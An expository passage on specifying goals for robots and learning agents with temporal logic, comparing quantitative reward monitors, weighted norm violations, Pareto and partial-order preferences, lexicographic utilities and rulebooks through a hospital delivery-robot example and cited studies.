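Nights A and B tie, although patients would sleep much better on night A. Night D scores higher than night C, although the noise is over the limit all night on D and for only one minute on C. This order is right if the hospital cares about the worst peak, but if it cares about sleep, it needs a measure that adds up noise over time.

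Averaging robustness over many runs creates a different problem. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) point out in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* that a few very good runs can give a policy a high average even if it often breaks the rule. Suppose one robot has a robustness of 20 on a fifth of nights and −1 on the rest, and another has a robustness of 1 every night. The first robot breaks the noise limit four nights out of five, yet its average is 3.2 and the second robot's is only 1.

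### Turning satisfaction values into rewards

Satisfaction values are useful to a learning agent because they can give it feedback before it finishes the task. With a Boolean formula, the agent usually earns a reward only once it has satisfied the formula, so an agent that explores at random may go a long time without learning anything. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) builds quantitative reward monitors that output a reward at every step.

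Their version of LTL[F] for finite traces is narrower than the original because it combines values using only minimum, maximum and negation, with no averages. Intermediate values come from the atomic propositions, which the designer grades between 0 and 1. In Cartpole, a standard test in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, "balanced" has the value 1 when the pole is vertical and falls linearly to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians (about 12 degrees).

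A monitor is a finite automaton with registers that store numbers. For "eventually", a register keeps the highest value so far; for "always", the lowest; and for "and", the smaller of the values in two other registers. After each step, the monitor updates its registers and outputs a reward, which is the value of the whole formula on the trace so far multiplied by a weight. The number of states and transitions grows only linearly with the length of the formula. With several formulas, the agent receives the sum of their rewards. In Cartpole, reaching and holding a position has a weight of 2 and staying balanced a weight of 4, so the trade-off between the two goals is still set outside the logic, by a weighted sum.

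Once the agent violates a safety formula, its reward stays fixed at zero or a negative number for the rest of the episode, whatever the other formulas would have earned. Adalat and Belardinelli want this rule to prevent a self-driving car from running a red light and then making up for it with good driving. If the hospital's ward rule were a safety formula, the robot would receive the same reward after an entry whether or not it notified a nurse, so it would again have no reason to prefer t2 to t3.

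They tested the monitors in 12 simulated environments, including classic control problems, small grid worlds and a set of safety tests from DeepMind. They compared rewards from a quantitative monitor, a Boolean monitor and a handcrafted reward function. The score for each was how much of the task the agent had completed at the end of an episode, averaged over training. The agents did not receive this score. The table shows half of the environments.

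| Environment | Handcrafted reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments, but the median advantage was only about two percentage points. It beat the handcrafted reward in three, one of them by a tenth of a point. The biggest gain was in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a jointed arm up to a target height. That gain is also the hardest to interpret, because the monitors differed in more than the grading of truth values. The quantitative monitor also had an additional formula that rewarded upward speed, and it gave five times as much weight to reaching the target.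 The Cartpole completion score may favour the quantitative monitor, because it is the average of the same two graded propositions that the monitor uses for its rewards.

Frozen Lake, the exception, is a grid with holes in the ice. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that distance is a poor measure of progress in such grids because it doesn't account for obstacles, so an agent can earn more reward by moving closer to the goal along a route that doesn't reach it.

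Using the value as the reward at every step also changes the objective. Suppose one ten-step trace has a value of 0.6 at every step, while another has a value of 0 for five steps and 1 for the remaining five. The second satisfies the formula better in the end, but its undiscounted rewards total only 5, while the first trace's total 6. The minimum also causes trouble during training. If the pole wobbles once and its balance drops to 0.3, the value of "always balanced" cannot rise above 0.3 for the rest of the episode, so this formula gives the agent little reason to steady the pole.

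Adalat and Belardinelli define the agent's state to include the state of the monitor's automaton but not the numbers in the registers. Two histories can therefore end in the same state but earn different rewards for the same next step, which standard learning methods assume cannot happen.

Bozkurt and colleagues address this problem for signal temporal logic, where robustness also depends on the whole history. They translate a formula into an automaton with a clock, which can check, for instance, whether a robot that leaves a region returns within one second. Several such deadlines may be running at once, so their reward machine keeps a list of clock readings together with the automaton's possible states. This list is part of the state the agent observes. It can grow without limit, so in practice they cap its length, and the agent loses reward if the machine discards an entry.

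Bozkurt and colleagues have the machine calculate the probability that the inequality holds, as if each measurement contained random noise, and use this rather than robustness for the reward. In their worked example, the target region lies between positions 3 and 5. A robot at 3 counts as inside with a probability of 0.5, at 3.1 with a probability of 0.6, and from 3.5 inwards with certainty. A wider margin than this does not increase the reward, so a few runs with very wide margins cannot make up for frequent violations. The rewards add up to at most 1, and they prove that a policy with an expected total of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The proof does not cover policies with a lower expected total.

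In their simulated tasks, the agent had to reach two regions in order, return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit and stay within safe limits throughout. They report that their method satisfied the formulas more often and achieved higher robustness than earlier methods that use robustness as the reward.

### Where the numbers come from

Designers turned to LTL because good rewards are hard to write. A sceptic could say that all these methods hide that difficulty, because designers now have to choose weights, discount factors and gradings for the atomic propositions. Adalat and Belardinelli partly concede this when they write that their monitor's advantage over a Boolean one depends entirely on how well the designer can measure progress in the particular environment.

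A designer can check some of the numbers with the people concerned. The factor of 0.8 for notifying a nurse came from asking the manager at what odds she would gamble on the side door. A discount factor of 0.9 implies that a guaranteed delivery at step 3 is worth the same as an 81% chance of delivery at step 1 and a 19% chance of no delivery, since 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729. If the manager finds that absurd, the factor is wrong. The exact numbers also matter less if the robot only maximises its worst-case value. Changing the value of t2 from 0.95 to 0.8 then makes no difference, because t2 still lies between t1 and t3. A designer who maximises the probability of satisfying a Boolean formula has also chosen numbers, 1 for satisfying it and 0 for violating it.

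Grading atomic propositions is harder to defend, especially when a formula takes the minimum of different quantities. Suppose "quiet" falls from 1 at silence to 0 at 60 decibels, and "near the patient" falls from 1 at the bedside to 0 at 100 metres. At 30 decibels and 60 metres, the values are 0.5 and 0.4, so the robot can raise the minimum only by moving closer. If the designer sets the zero point for distance at 200 metres instead, the distance value becomes 0.7, and the robot can raise the minimum only by becoming quieter. The hospital's wishes don't determine which zero point is right, and the designer may not notice that the choice affects the robot's priorities.

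Robust LTL, which Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider introduced in 2016, avoids such choices by grading formulas without any numbers from the designer. It gives "always φ" one of five grades, depending on whether φ holds at every moment, at every moment from some point on, again and again forever, at least once, or never. A robot that enters the ward once and stays out forever afterward gets the second-best grade for "always outside the ward", and one that keeps going in and out gets the third-best. But these grades are the same for every task. Both t2 and t3 get the second-best grade on the ward rule if the robot leaves the ward for good, and the grades don't specify how much delay the robot should accept to stay out.

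## Weighing several goals and leaving some unranked

A trade-off is a rate at which a person would give up some of one goal to get more of another. The weighted average ¾ F d + ¼ G ¬w includes such a rate, because delivery has three times the weight of a quiet ward. The conjunction F d ∧ G ¬w combines the same two goals without a rate, because achieving only one of them counts as no better than achieving neither.

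### An exchange rate between delivery and quiet

Suppose the hospital has to choose between two policies. Policy X delivers the medicine with probability 0.9 and stays out of the quiet ward with probability 0.5. Policy Y delivers with probability 0.6 and stays out with probability 0.9. If the manager gives delivery a weight of λ and quiet a weight of 1 − λ, the policies have these values:

X: 0.9λ + 0.5(1 − λ) = 0.5 + 0.4λ

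Y: 0.6λ + 0.9(1 − λ) = 0.9 − 0.3λ

X is better exactly when λ is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. In every hundred rounds, switching from Y to X gains 30 deliveries and loses 40 quiet rounds, so the manager should switch if she would give up more than 4/3 quiet rounds for one more delivery. With a weight of 3/4 on deliveries and 1/4 on quiet rounds, X scores 0.8 and Y scores 0.675.

An agent that maximises the probability of F d ∧ G ¬w needs the probability that both goals succeed in the same round. The goals' separate probabilities only bound this joint probability. The table adds a third policy, Z, to show how wide the bounds can be.

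| Policy | Delivers | Stays quiet | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 | between 0.4 and 0.5 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.9 | between 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Z | 0.7 | 0.7 | between 0.4 and 0.7 |

Ranking policies by the probability of the conjunction never puts X above Y, even if the manager cares about almost nothing except delivery. Z's rank depends on how its two kinds of failure are correlated. If Z fails at both goals in the same rounds, it achieves both with probability 0.7 and ranks first. If its failures never coincide, the probability is 0.4 and Y ranks first. Under a weighted sum, Z scores 0.7 whatever λ is, while the better of X and Y always scores at least 0.72. Ranking by the conjunction can therefore put first a policy that no choice of weights would.

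That may still be what the hospital wants. If the medicine doesn't help a patient whom the robot has woken on the way, only rounds that achieve both goals count. More generally, the hospital could assign a value a to delivery, a value b to quiet and a bonus c for achieving both. The weighted sum sets c to 0, and the conjunction sets a and b to 0. A manager who wants something in between has to choose all three values.

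### Paying for violations

When no policy can obey every norm, as during the building work, maximising the probability of their conjunction gives the robot no guidance. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, solve this by letting the agent suspend norms at a price. Each norm is an LTL formula with a positive weight. At every step, the agent chooses a physical action and also decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps a norm, the norm's automaton reads the step as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state, as though the step had not happened, and the agent pays the norm's weight. The total cost is

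violation cost = Σ γ^t × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

where γ is a discount factor. The planner combines the MDP with the automata for all the norms. It then looks for the policy that leads to acceptance by every automaton at the lowest expected cost.

The method was tested on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and four weighted norms: keeping the rooms clean (1), not talking to people while they are speaking (5), avoiding damage to itself (200), and not injuring people or allowing them to come to harm (40,000). When the robot found a puddle that could damage it, it waited three steps for the water to evaporate, because waiting carried a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97, against 200 for vacuuming up the water. When it found broken glass, it vacuumed up the glass and accepted the damage. A person had a 12.5% chance of walking into the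 room at each step, so ignoring the glass for even one step carried an expected penalty of 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001.

In the last scenario, the robot could warn the person about the glass, but this might interrupt a phone call. The interruption had an expected cost of 3.96, and leaving the glass on the floor forever cost 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 was less than the cost of 200 for the robot to damage itself by cleaning up, so it gave the warning and left the glass where it was. The decision depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.995, leaving the glass forever would itself cost 200, and the robot would do better to clean up. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable, but they point out that the average cost per step, an obvious alternative, would ignore temporary violations.

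The weights also imply trade-offs that a designer may not have intended. With a weight of 40,000 on injury to a person and 200 on each step of damage to the robot, the robot should accept a risk of injury of up to 1 in 200 to avoid one step of damage to itself. Weights this far apart resemble a strict priority, but they still allow some risk of injury to prevent damage.

Suspension works for "always" norms but not for a goal such as F d, whose automaton accepts only after it has read a delivery. If delivery is impossible, the robot has no acceptable policy, however many steps it skips. The designer can avoid this by stating the goal as a continuing duty, "always, the patient has the medicine", which the robot has to suspend at every step until it delivers. Suppose this duty has a weight of 1 per minute and the ward rule has a weight of 10 per minute. Ignoring discounting, a two-minute shortcut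 through the ward adds a penalty of 20, so the robot will take it only to save more than 20 minutes of delay. A manager can judge whether she agrees with that threshold.

The idea of accepting a penalty to skip a step came from earlier work on least-violating planning by Jana Tumova and others. Kasenberg and Scheutz explain that those methods used finite traces and environments without chance. Adding chance makes the problem larger, and the running time of their own method grows exponentially with the number of norms. With four norms, each physical action comes in 16 versions, one for each combination of norms kept and suspended.

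### Hard and soft formulas

Some requirements should not be traded off at all. *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) separates one hard LTL formula from several soft ones, each of the form "always φ". The algorithm checks whether any controller satisfies the hard formula and, if so, constructs one that has the highest value on the soft formulas among those that do. *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) extends this to soft formulas of any form, provided the designer lists acceptable relaxations of each. For the ward rule, the list might contain G ¬w, F G ¬w and G F ¬w, which match the top three grades of robust LTL. The algorithm encodes the search as a MaxSAT problem, where a solution must meet all the hard constraints and maximize the total weight of the soft constraints it meets.

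The value assigned to each combination of satisfied soft formulas determines how they trade off against each other. If that value is the number of satisfied formulas, a rule about the quiet ward matters as much as a rule about where to park. Counting also makes the result depend on how the designer divides up the rules. Splitting the ward rule into one formula for the east door and one for the west door can double its weight, even though the hospital's priorities have not changed.

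PDDL3, a planning language that Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long designed for the 2006 International Planning Competition, requires the designer to state explicitly how much each violation counts relative to the others. The designer names each soft constraint on the plan's trajectory and writes a formula that adds up penalties for the constraints the plan violates. The language has constructs for common temporal patterns such as "always", "sometime" and "sometime after", the last of which suits the rule about notifying a nurse. The hospital could set a penalty of 6 for failing to deliver, 3 for entering the ward and 1 for an entry without a later notification. The traces t1 to t5 would then have total penalties of 0, 3, 4, 6 and 10.

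These penalties make a missed delivery twice as bad as an intrusion. They also make one intrusion as bad as ten, because the penalty for violating the ward constraint applies only once per plan. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method would instead penalize the robot for every step it spent in the ward. A weight of 3 therefore means little unless the designer also specifies whether it applies once per plan or once per step.

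### What Pareto optimality leaves open

A manager who does not want to fix λ can still reject some policies. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as likely to achieve each goal and more likely to achieve at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, because X is better at delivering and Y is better at staying quiet. Z can be ruled out if the robot can choose between policies at random. Choosing X with probability 1/3 and Y otherwise gives the same delivery probability as Z, 0.7, and a higher quiet probability, about 0.77.

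Pareto optimality does not help the manager choose between X and Y, and it also fails to rule out policies that she would never consider. Suppose every attempt at delivery carries a small risk of straying into the ward. Then only a robot that never attempts a delivery stays quiet with probability 1. Staying in the charging dock all day is therefore Pareto optimal, even though the patients get no medicine.

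### Preferences that people decline to complete

The manager can rule out that policy if she is willing to compare some outcomes. She may be certain that t1 is best, that t5 is worst, and that t2, where the robot reports its intrusion, is better than t3, where it tells nobody. But she may decline to rank t2 or t3 against t4, where the ward stays quiet and the patient goes without medicine. Such a preference is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of outcomes but not others.

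*Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) gives two reasons why preferences may stay incomplete. There may be too many pairs of outcomes to ask about. Ten goals, for example, can succeed or fail in 1,024 combinations, which makes 523,776 pairs. A person may also find two outcomes incomparable, as in a trolley problem that sets the lives of passengers against those of pedestrians. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) adds that an agent may have to act on partial information, for instance after losing contact with its server.

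Leaving two outcomes unranked is different from calling them equal. If t4 were exactly as good as both t2 and t3, then t2 and t3 would be equally good, which the manager denies. But she can leave t4 unranked against both t2 and t3 without contradicting herself.

In *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, Son and Pontelli designed a language that lets users weigh several goals and leave some plans unranked. Its simplest statements, called basic desires, are temporal formulas about the states and actions of a plan. Users can put basic desires in order of importance and then combine several of these orderings. In one example, a traveller going to school wants to save both time and money. A taxi is fastest and walking is cheapest, so the preferred plan depends on whether the traveller ranks time above cost. The traveller can avoid this choice by combining the two orderings with the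 operator &, which ranks one plan above another only if both orderings do. The taxi and the walk then stay unranked.

This operator can leave too many traces unranked. If the hospital uses & to combine F d with G ¬w, t1 does not rank above t2, because both include a delivery and so tie on F d. A second operator, written |, ranks one trace above another if it is higher in one ordering and higher or tied in the other. It puts t1 above t2 and leaves t3 and t4 unranked. This is Pareto dominance again, applied to single traces instead of policies.

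### From formulas to traces

In an uncertain environment, a policy can produce many traces, so the robot also needs to compare probabilities of unranked outcomes. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) builds such a comparison from a partial order on LTLf formulas, beginning with a ranking of traces.

1. The user lists some formulas and says which are better than which. Every trace must satisfy at least one of them, so the list may need a final formula meaning "none of the above".
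2. For each trace, the method collects the formulas that the trace satisfies and removes any that rank below another one in the collection.
3. One trace is at least as good as another if each of its remaining formulas is at least as good as some remaining formula of the other trace. Two traces are equally good if they have the same remaining formulas.
4. One automaton per formula reads the trace, and all of them run in parallel. Their combined state at the end shows which formulas the trace satisfies. The algorithm groups the states that have the same remaining formulas and records which groups are better than which.

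The result is a preference automaton, which has a graph of better and worse groups of states instead of a set of accepting states. For the hospital, the list could have F d ∧ G ¬w at the top, "neither goal" at the bottom, and F d and G ¬w unranked in between. Then t1 is best, t5 is worst, and t2 and t3 tie, with neither ranked against t4. Adding a formula about the nurse would separate t2 from t3.

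Without the conjunction at the top, the method would rank t2 above t1, although t1 achieves everything that t2 does and also keeps the ward quiet. Both F d and G ¬w would remain for t1, but only F d for t2. By the rule in step 3, t2 would be at least as good as t1, because F d is at least as good as itself. But t1 would not be at least as good as t2, because G ¬w is not at least as good as F d. Under Kulkarni and Fu's earlier definition, achieving two unranked goals is unranked against achieving one of them, which is still not what most people mean. A designer who wants both goals has to say so with a separate formula, their conjunction, although it cannot state a trade-off.

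### From traces to policies

The second part of the method ranks policies using stochastic orders, which compare two policies by their probabilities of ending in certain sets of outcomes. One policy dominates another if it is at least as likely to end in each of these sets and more likely to end in at least one. Rahmani and colleagues study three such orders, weak, weak* and strong, which differ in the sets they use.

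- The weak order uses, for each outcome, the set of outcomes at least as good as that one.
- The weak* order uses, for each outcome, the set that remains after removing that outcome and everything worse.
- The strong order uses every set that contains all the outcomes better than any of its members.

If the user has ranked every pair of outcomes, the three orders agree. For the hospital's incomplete preference, they compare the following probabilities.

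| Probability that the robot | Weak | Weak* | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| delivers and stays quiet | yes | no | yes |
| delivers | yes | yes | yes |
| stays quiet | yes | yes | yes |
| achieves at least one of the two | no | yes | yes |

X and Y remain unranked under all three orders, since X is more likely to deliver and Y is more likely to stay quiet. The orders can rank other policies differently. One of the paper's examples, put in hospital terms, compares two policies, R and S. R delivers but enters the ward in 50% of rounds, stays quiet without delivering in 30% and fails at both goals in 20%. S achieves both goals in 30% of rounds, delivers but enters the ward in 20% and fails at both in 50%. Both policies deliver in half of the rounds and stay quiet in 30%, so they tie under every weighted sum of the two goals. The weak order ranks S higher because it sometimes achieves both goals,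 the weak* order ranks R higher because it fails at both less often, and the strong order leaves them unranked.

The manager's comparisons of traces therefore do not determine how the robot should compare policies. When the designer chooses an order over policies, they also decide whether perfect rounds can make up for disastrous ones.

### The bee robot's choices

To find a policy, the planner treats the probability of each set as a separate objective. Rahmani and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal policy for these objectives is undominated under the chosen stochastic order. They tested the planner on a simulated bee robot that pollinates flowers in a garden. The robot's battery lasts 12 steps, rain prevents pollination, and the robot has to hide when a bird comes into its cell. The owner, Bob, most wants it to pollinate the tulips and then another kind of flower. The outcome he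 wants least is for it to pollinate no flowers, only daisies or only orchids. Pollinating only the tulips and pollinating two kinds of flower without starting with the tulips both fall in between, and he does not rank them against each other.

For each stochastic order, the planner computed 1,000 policies by maximising randomly weighted sums of the objectives. As the theorem implies, no policy dominated another computed under the same order, but the policies behaved very differently. Under the weak order, one policy pollinated two kinds without starting with the tulips in 81% of runs and pollinated only the tulips in 12%. For another policy, those figures were 1% and 74%. In the authors' 2022 experiment, which used 100 sets of weights, one policy was practically certain to pollinate two kinds without starting with the tulips. Bob's stated preferences gave no reason to choose any of these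 policies over the others.

With equal weights, the planner treats the two middle outcomes as equally good, although Bob left them unranked. Under the weak order, the three objectives are to achieve the best outcome, the best or the first middle outcome, and the best or the second middle outcome. The best outcome counts towards all three and is worth 1, while each middle outcome counts towards one and is worth 1/3. With equal weights under the other orders, a middle outcome is worth 1/2 (strong) or 2/3 (weak*).

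This helps explain what happened when the researchers made the robot's movements unreliable, so it reached the intended cell only 70% of the time. The table shows the results with equal weights.

| Movement and order | Tulips, then another kind | Two kinds, tulips not first | Tulips only | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, all three orders | 24.1% | 5.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% |
| Unreliable, weak | 0.8% | 82.1% | 12.0% | 5.1% |
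| Unreliable, strong | 0.2% | 93.1% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Unreliable, weak* | 0.0% | 95.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% |

The robot heads for the tulips when its movement is reliable, because having pollinated them is an acceptable fallback if it runs out of time, but it switches to the other flowers when unreliable movement makes the tulips too risky. The more a middle outcome is worth, the less risk the robot takes to reach the best one. The switch is rational, since a fixed exchange rate should lead to different choices when the odds change. But Bob could not have predicted it from his own ranking, and he never chose the exchange rate behind it.

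Kulkarni and Fu avoid weights by ignoring the size of probabilities. At each step, their planner works out which outcomes the robot can guarantee. It looks for moves that might let the robot guarantee something better, and rejects any that might leave the robot with a worse guarantee. In one example, a cleaning robot can guarantee a visit to region A, but visiting B or E would be better, and those two are unranked. The robot can't guarantee which of the two it will reach, but moving west ensures that it reaches one of them. The method needs no numbers from the user, but one version of it treats a 1% chance of improvement like a 99% chance, and a robot that follows it will refuse even a tiny risk to its present guarantee.

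### Where the missing comparisons come from

A robot that has to act under uncertainty needs numbers even if the user gives only a ranking. Li, Rahmani and Fu (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, let a user write "this if possible, otherwise that", and convert the list into evenly spaced dissatisfaction scores. Three options t1, t2 and t3, listed from best to worst, score 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and a trace that satisfies none of them scores 1. The planner minimises the expected score, so a certain t2 is exactly as good as an even chance of t1 or t3. The manager would want an 80% chance of t1 before she took that gamble, so the even spacing imposes a trade-off she does not accept, even though the ranking is correct.

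A better way to get weights is to ask about the choices that depend on them. To choose between X and Y, the manager only has to say whether she would give up 40 quiet rounds for 30 more deliveries, which does not require an exact λ. If she is sure that λ lies between 0.6 and 0.8, X is the better policy and further questions are unnecessary. If she can only place it between 0.5 and 0.7, the choice remains open, and the planner can show her both policies with their probabilities.

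An incomplete ranking can also arise when several people have complete rankings that disagree. Suppose a pharmacist ranks an intrusive delivery above a quiet round without one, and the ward sister ranks them the other way round. Each ranks achieving both goals first and achieving neither last. The comparisons they agree on form exactly the partial order in the hospital's preference automaton. Rahmani and colleagues use a general theorem that several complete rankings can represent any partial order on finitely many outcomes in this way. To rank the two disputed outcomes with a weight, the designer would have to decide how much the pharmacist's opinion counts against the ward sister's, which is a decision for the hospital.

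Leaving two outcomes unranked can therefore accurately represent what people want, and a planner that forces a ranking may misrepresent them. But if the manager has a view on how the outcomes compare and nobody has asked her, the missing ranking is a defect, and the robot should ask her if it has time. If she really can't compare them, more questions will not help, and either choice is consistent with her preferences.

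The robot still has to be careful when it makes several such choices in a row. Suppose it plans to deliver through the ward and notify a nurse (t2). It may switch to staying idle (t4), since the manager has not ranked the two. Later it may switch to delivering through the ward without notifying anyone (t3), since she has not ranked t3 against t4 either. Each switch is permissible, but together they replace t2 with t3, which she considers worse. To prevent this, the robot has to remember the plans it has given up and reject any new plan that ranks below one of them.

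## Strict priorities among goals

A lexicographic order compares options by the most important criterion first and uses each lower criterion only to break ties. Dictionaries order words this way, putting "azure" before "baby" because a comes before b, whatever the later letters are. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that the robot must never run into anybody, written G ¬h, and ranks it above everything else. The policy with the lower probability of a collision is then better, however many deliveries it misses, and deliveries matter only when two policies are equally likely to cause a collision.

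Under a strict priority on safety, the delivery robot never accepts a higher risk of collision in order to make a delivery. No weighted sum has this effect, because any finite weight on safety leaves some risk of collision that the robot will accept for a delivery, as with the vacuum-cleaning robot's weights for injury and damage.

Temporal logic can state each of the hospital's goals, for example as G ¬h, F d and G ¬w. The priority is an order on the three formulas, so it has to come from outside them.

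### Utility without continuity

Strict priorities conflict with continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for representing preferences by a single utility. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the conditions as four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The first two make up the consistent ranking described earlier. Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other, and transitivity means that if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r. The paper's version of continuity requires that if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

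The hospital's collision rule violates continuity. Let p be a safe delivery, q a safe round without a delivery, and r a collision. Any mixture of p and r with any chance of r is worse than q, and p alone is better than q, so no mixture is exactly as good as q.

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence have utilities even without the continuity axiom, but each utility is a list of numbers. The agent compares options lexicographically, taking the expected value of each entry and using a later entry only when all earlier ones tie. Anyone who accepts these three axioms, but whose preferences no single number can represent, must therefore have strict priorities.

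These lists do not set a rate for trading one goal against another. Adding 100 times the first entry to the second changes no comparison, because the second entry matters only when the first entries are equal. So two lists of utilities can look very different and represent the same preferences.

Hausner's theorem does not specify how many numbers each list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a simple case that needs exactly two. They assume that one outcome, o†, is infinitely bad, and call the assumption Safety First:

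ε o† + (1 − ε) p ≺ q, for all lotteries p and q over safe outcomes and every ε > 0.

Any chance of o† makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, each safe outcome has the utility (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility, and o† has the utility (−1, 0). A lottery that is safe with probability α has α − 1 as its first entry. Suppose a delivery has u = 1 and a round without one has u = 0. A policy that collides 1% of the time and otherwise delivers scores (−0.01, 0.99). Staying in the charging dock scores (0, 0), which is better because the first entry takes priority.

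The axiom also treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad. A collision that bruises a visitor and one that kills a patient both score (−1, 0), so a hospital that wants to distinguish them needs a scale that ranks unsafe outcomes by severity.

To apply the theory to an agent that acts step by step, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called memorylessness. It requires each event either to leave all preferences about the future unchanged or to make the agent indifferent to everything that follows. Rewards then accumulate much as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the two-number case, each event's reward is multiplied by the probability that the rest of the history is safe. A delivery worth 10 therefore counts as 9.5 if the robot has a 5% chance of a collision on the way back.

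Many temporal norms violate memorylessness. For example, the hospital cares whether the robot notifies a nurse only after the robot has entered the ward. A designer can restore the axiom by including the relevant history in each event's definition, so that notifying a nurse of an unreported entry is a different event from notifying one unnecessarily.

### Priorities and constraints

A constrained MDP is another way to protect an important goal. The agent maximises one expected reward subject to limits on other expected values, such as a collision risk of at most 1%. Suppose the robot delivers 60% of the time on a slow route with no collision risk, and 90% of the time on a fast route with a 2% collision risk. Under the 1% limit, the robot does best by choosing each route with probability 0.5, which gives a 75% delivery rate and a collision risk of exactly 1%. With a strict priority on safety,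 it always takes the slow route.

Like the earlier wish for at least a 50% chance of delivery, the constraint violates independence. The fast route is worse than the slow one because it exceeds the limit, but an even mixture of the two is better than the slow route. The constraint also violates continuity.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment with discounting, an agent with lexicographic rewards always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, depends only on the current state and is best from every starting state. Ordinary MDPs have the same property. In a constrained MDP, however, the agent may have to randomise, and the best stationary policy may depend on where the agent starts.

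Their theorem assumes that the agent discounts every criterion, including the most important one. The Safety First utilities do not discount safety, so the theorem does not directly cover them. The gap looks easy to close in a finite environment, because a robot that always chooses actions that preserve its best achievable chance of staying safe achieves that chance.

A strict priority also has an advantage over a fixed limit when no policy can meet the limit. If building work raises the lowest possible collision risk to 3%, the problem constrained to 1% has no solution, but a lexicographic agent still aims for the lowest possible risk.

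### Rulebooks

Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, designed a way to combine strict priorities with degrees of violation and unranked goals. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) define a rule as a function that gives each trace a violation score of 0 or more, where 0 means full compliance. Their framework has no concept of an infeasible task. If every available outcome is terrible, the car should still choose the least terrible one.

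The choice of score determines what a car does when it has to break a rule. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h. If any violation scores 1, a car that has already exceeded the limit cannot lower its score by slowing down. If the score is the time spent above the limit, the car will keep the violation short, and if the designer multiplies that time by the maximum excess speed, the car will also keep the excess small. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision will at least brake.

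A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs unranked. It ranks traces as follows:

Trace x is at least as good as trace y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, y violates some higher-priority rule more than x does.

A violation is excusable only if it reduces the violation of a more important rule. If the priorities rank every rule above or below every other, they define a lexicographic order on traces.

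The hospital's five traces illustrate the definition. Leaving collisions aside, the designer can use three rules, whose scores count missed deliveries, entries into the ward and entries the robot does not report.

| Trace | Missed deliveries | Entries | Unreported entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1: delivers, does not enter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t2: delivers, enters, notifies a nurse | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| t3: delivers, enters, notifies nobody | 0 | 1 | 1 |
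| t4: neither delivers nor enters | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| t5: enters, notifies nobody, does not deliver | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With no priorities among the rules, t1 is best, t5 is worst, t2 is better than t3, and t4 is not ranked against either t2 or t3. This is the incomplete preference the manager had when she declined to compare intrusion with a missed delivery. If she ranks delivery above the other two rules, the order becomes t1, t2, t3, t4, t5. If she ranks entries above delivery instead, t4 moves to second.

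Censi and colleagues give a similar example with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane. The most important rule is not to get stuck, and the least important is to take a short path. Staying in the lane and keeping a minimum distance from the obstacle fall between these, and neither has priority over the other. Squeezing past within the lane and swerving across the line are therefore both better than stopping, but the rulebook does not rank one above the other. A regulator could leave this choice to the manufacturer, who could settle it by ranking one of the two middle rules above the other.

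Designers can refine a rulebook in three ways without reversing any strict preference between traces. They can add a priority, add a new rule below all the others, or merge rules of equal rank into one, for example with a weighted sum of their scores. Weights therefore remain useful among rules of equal rank. In one simulated lane change, the planner weighted the amount of turning against how close to a junction the car changed lanes, and the car's path depended on the weight.

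Another simulation shows how much the order of two rules can matter. A car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. It needs almost 13 metres to stop. If the car treats all collisions alike, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and will hit the vehicle there at a lower speed. If avoiding at-fault collisions has strict priority, it stays in its lane and collides at a higher speed.

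Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules. They estimate that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals", in roughly a dozen priority groups. They think the only clearly settled priority is that human safety comes first. They argue that national regulations should set the other priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate.

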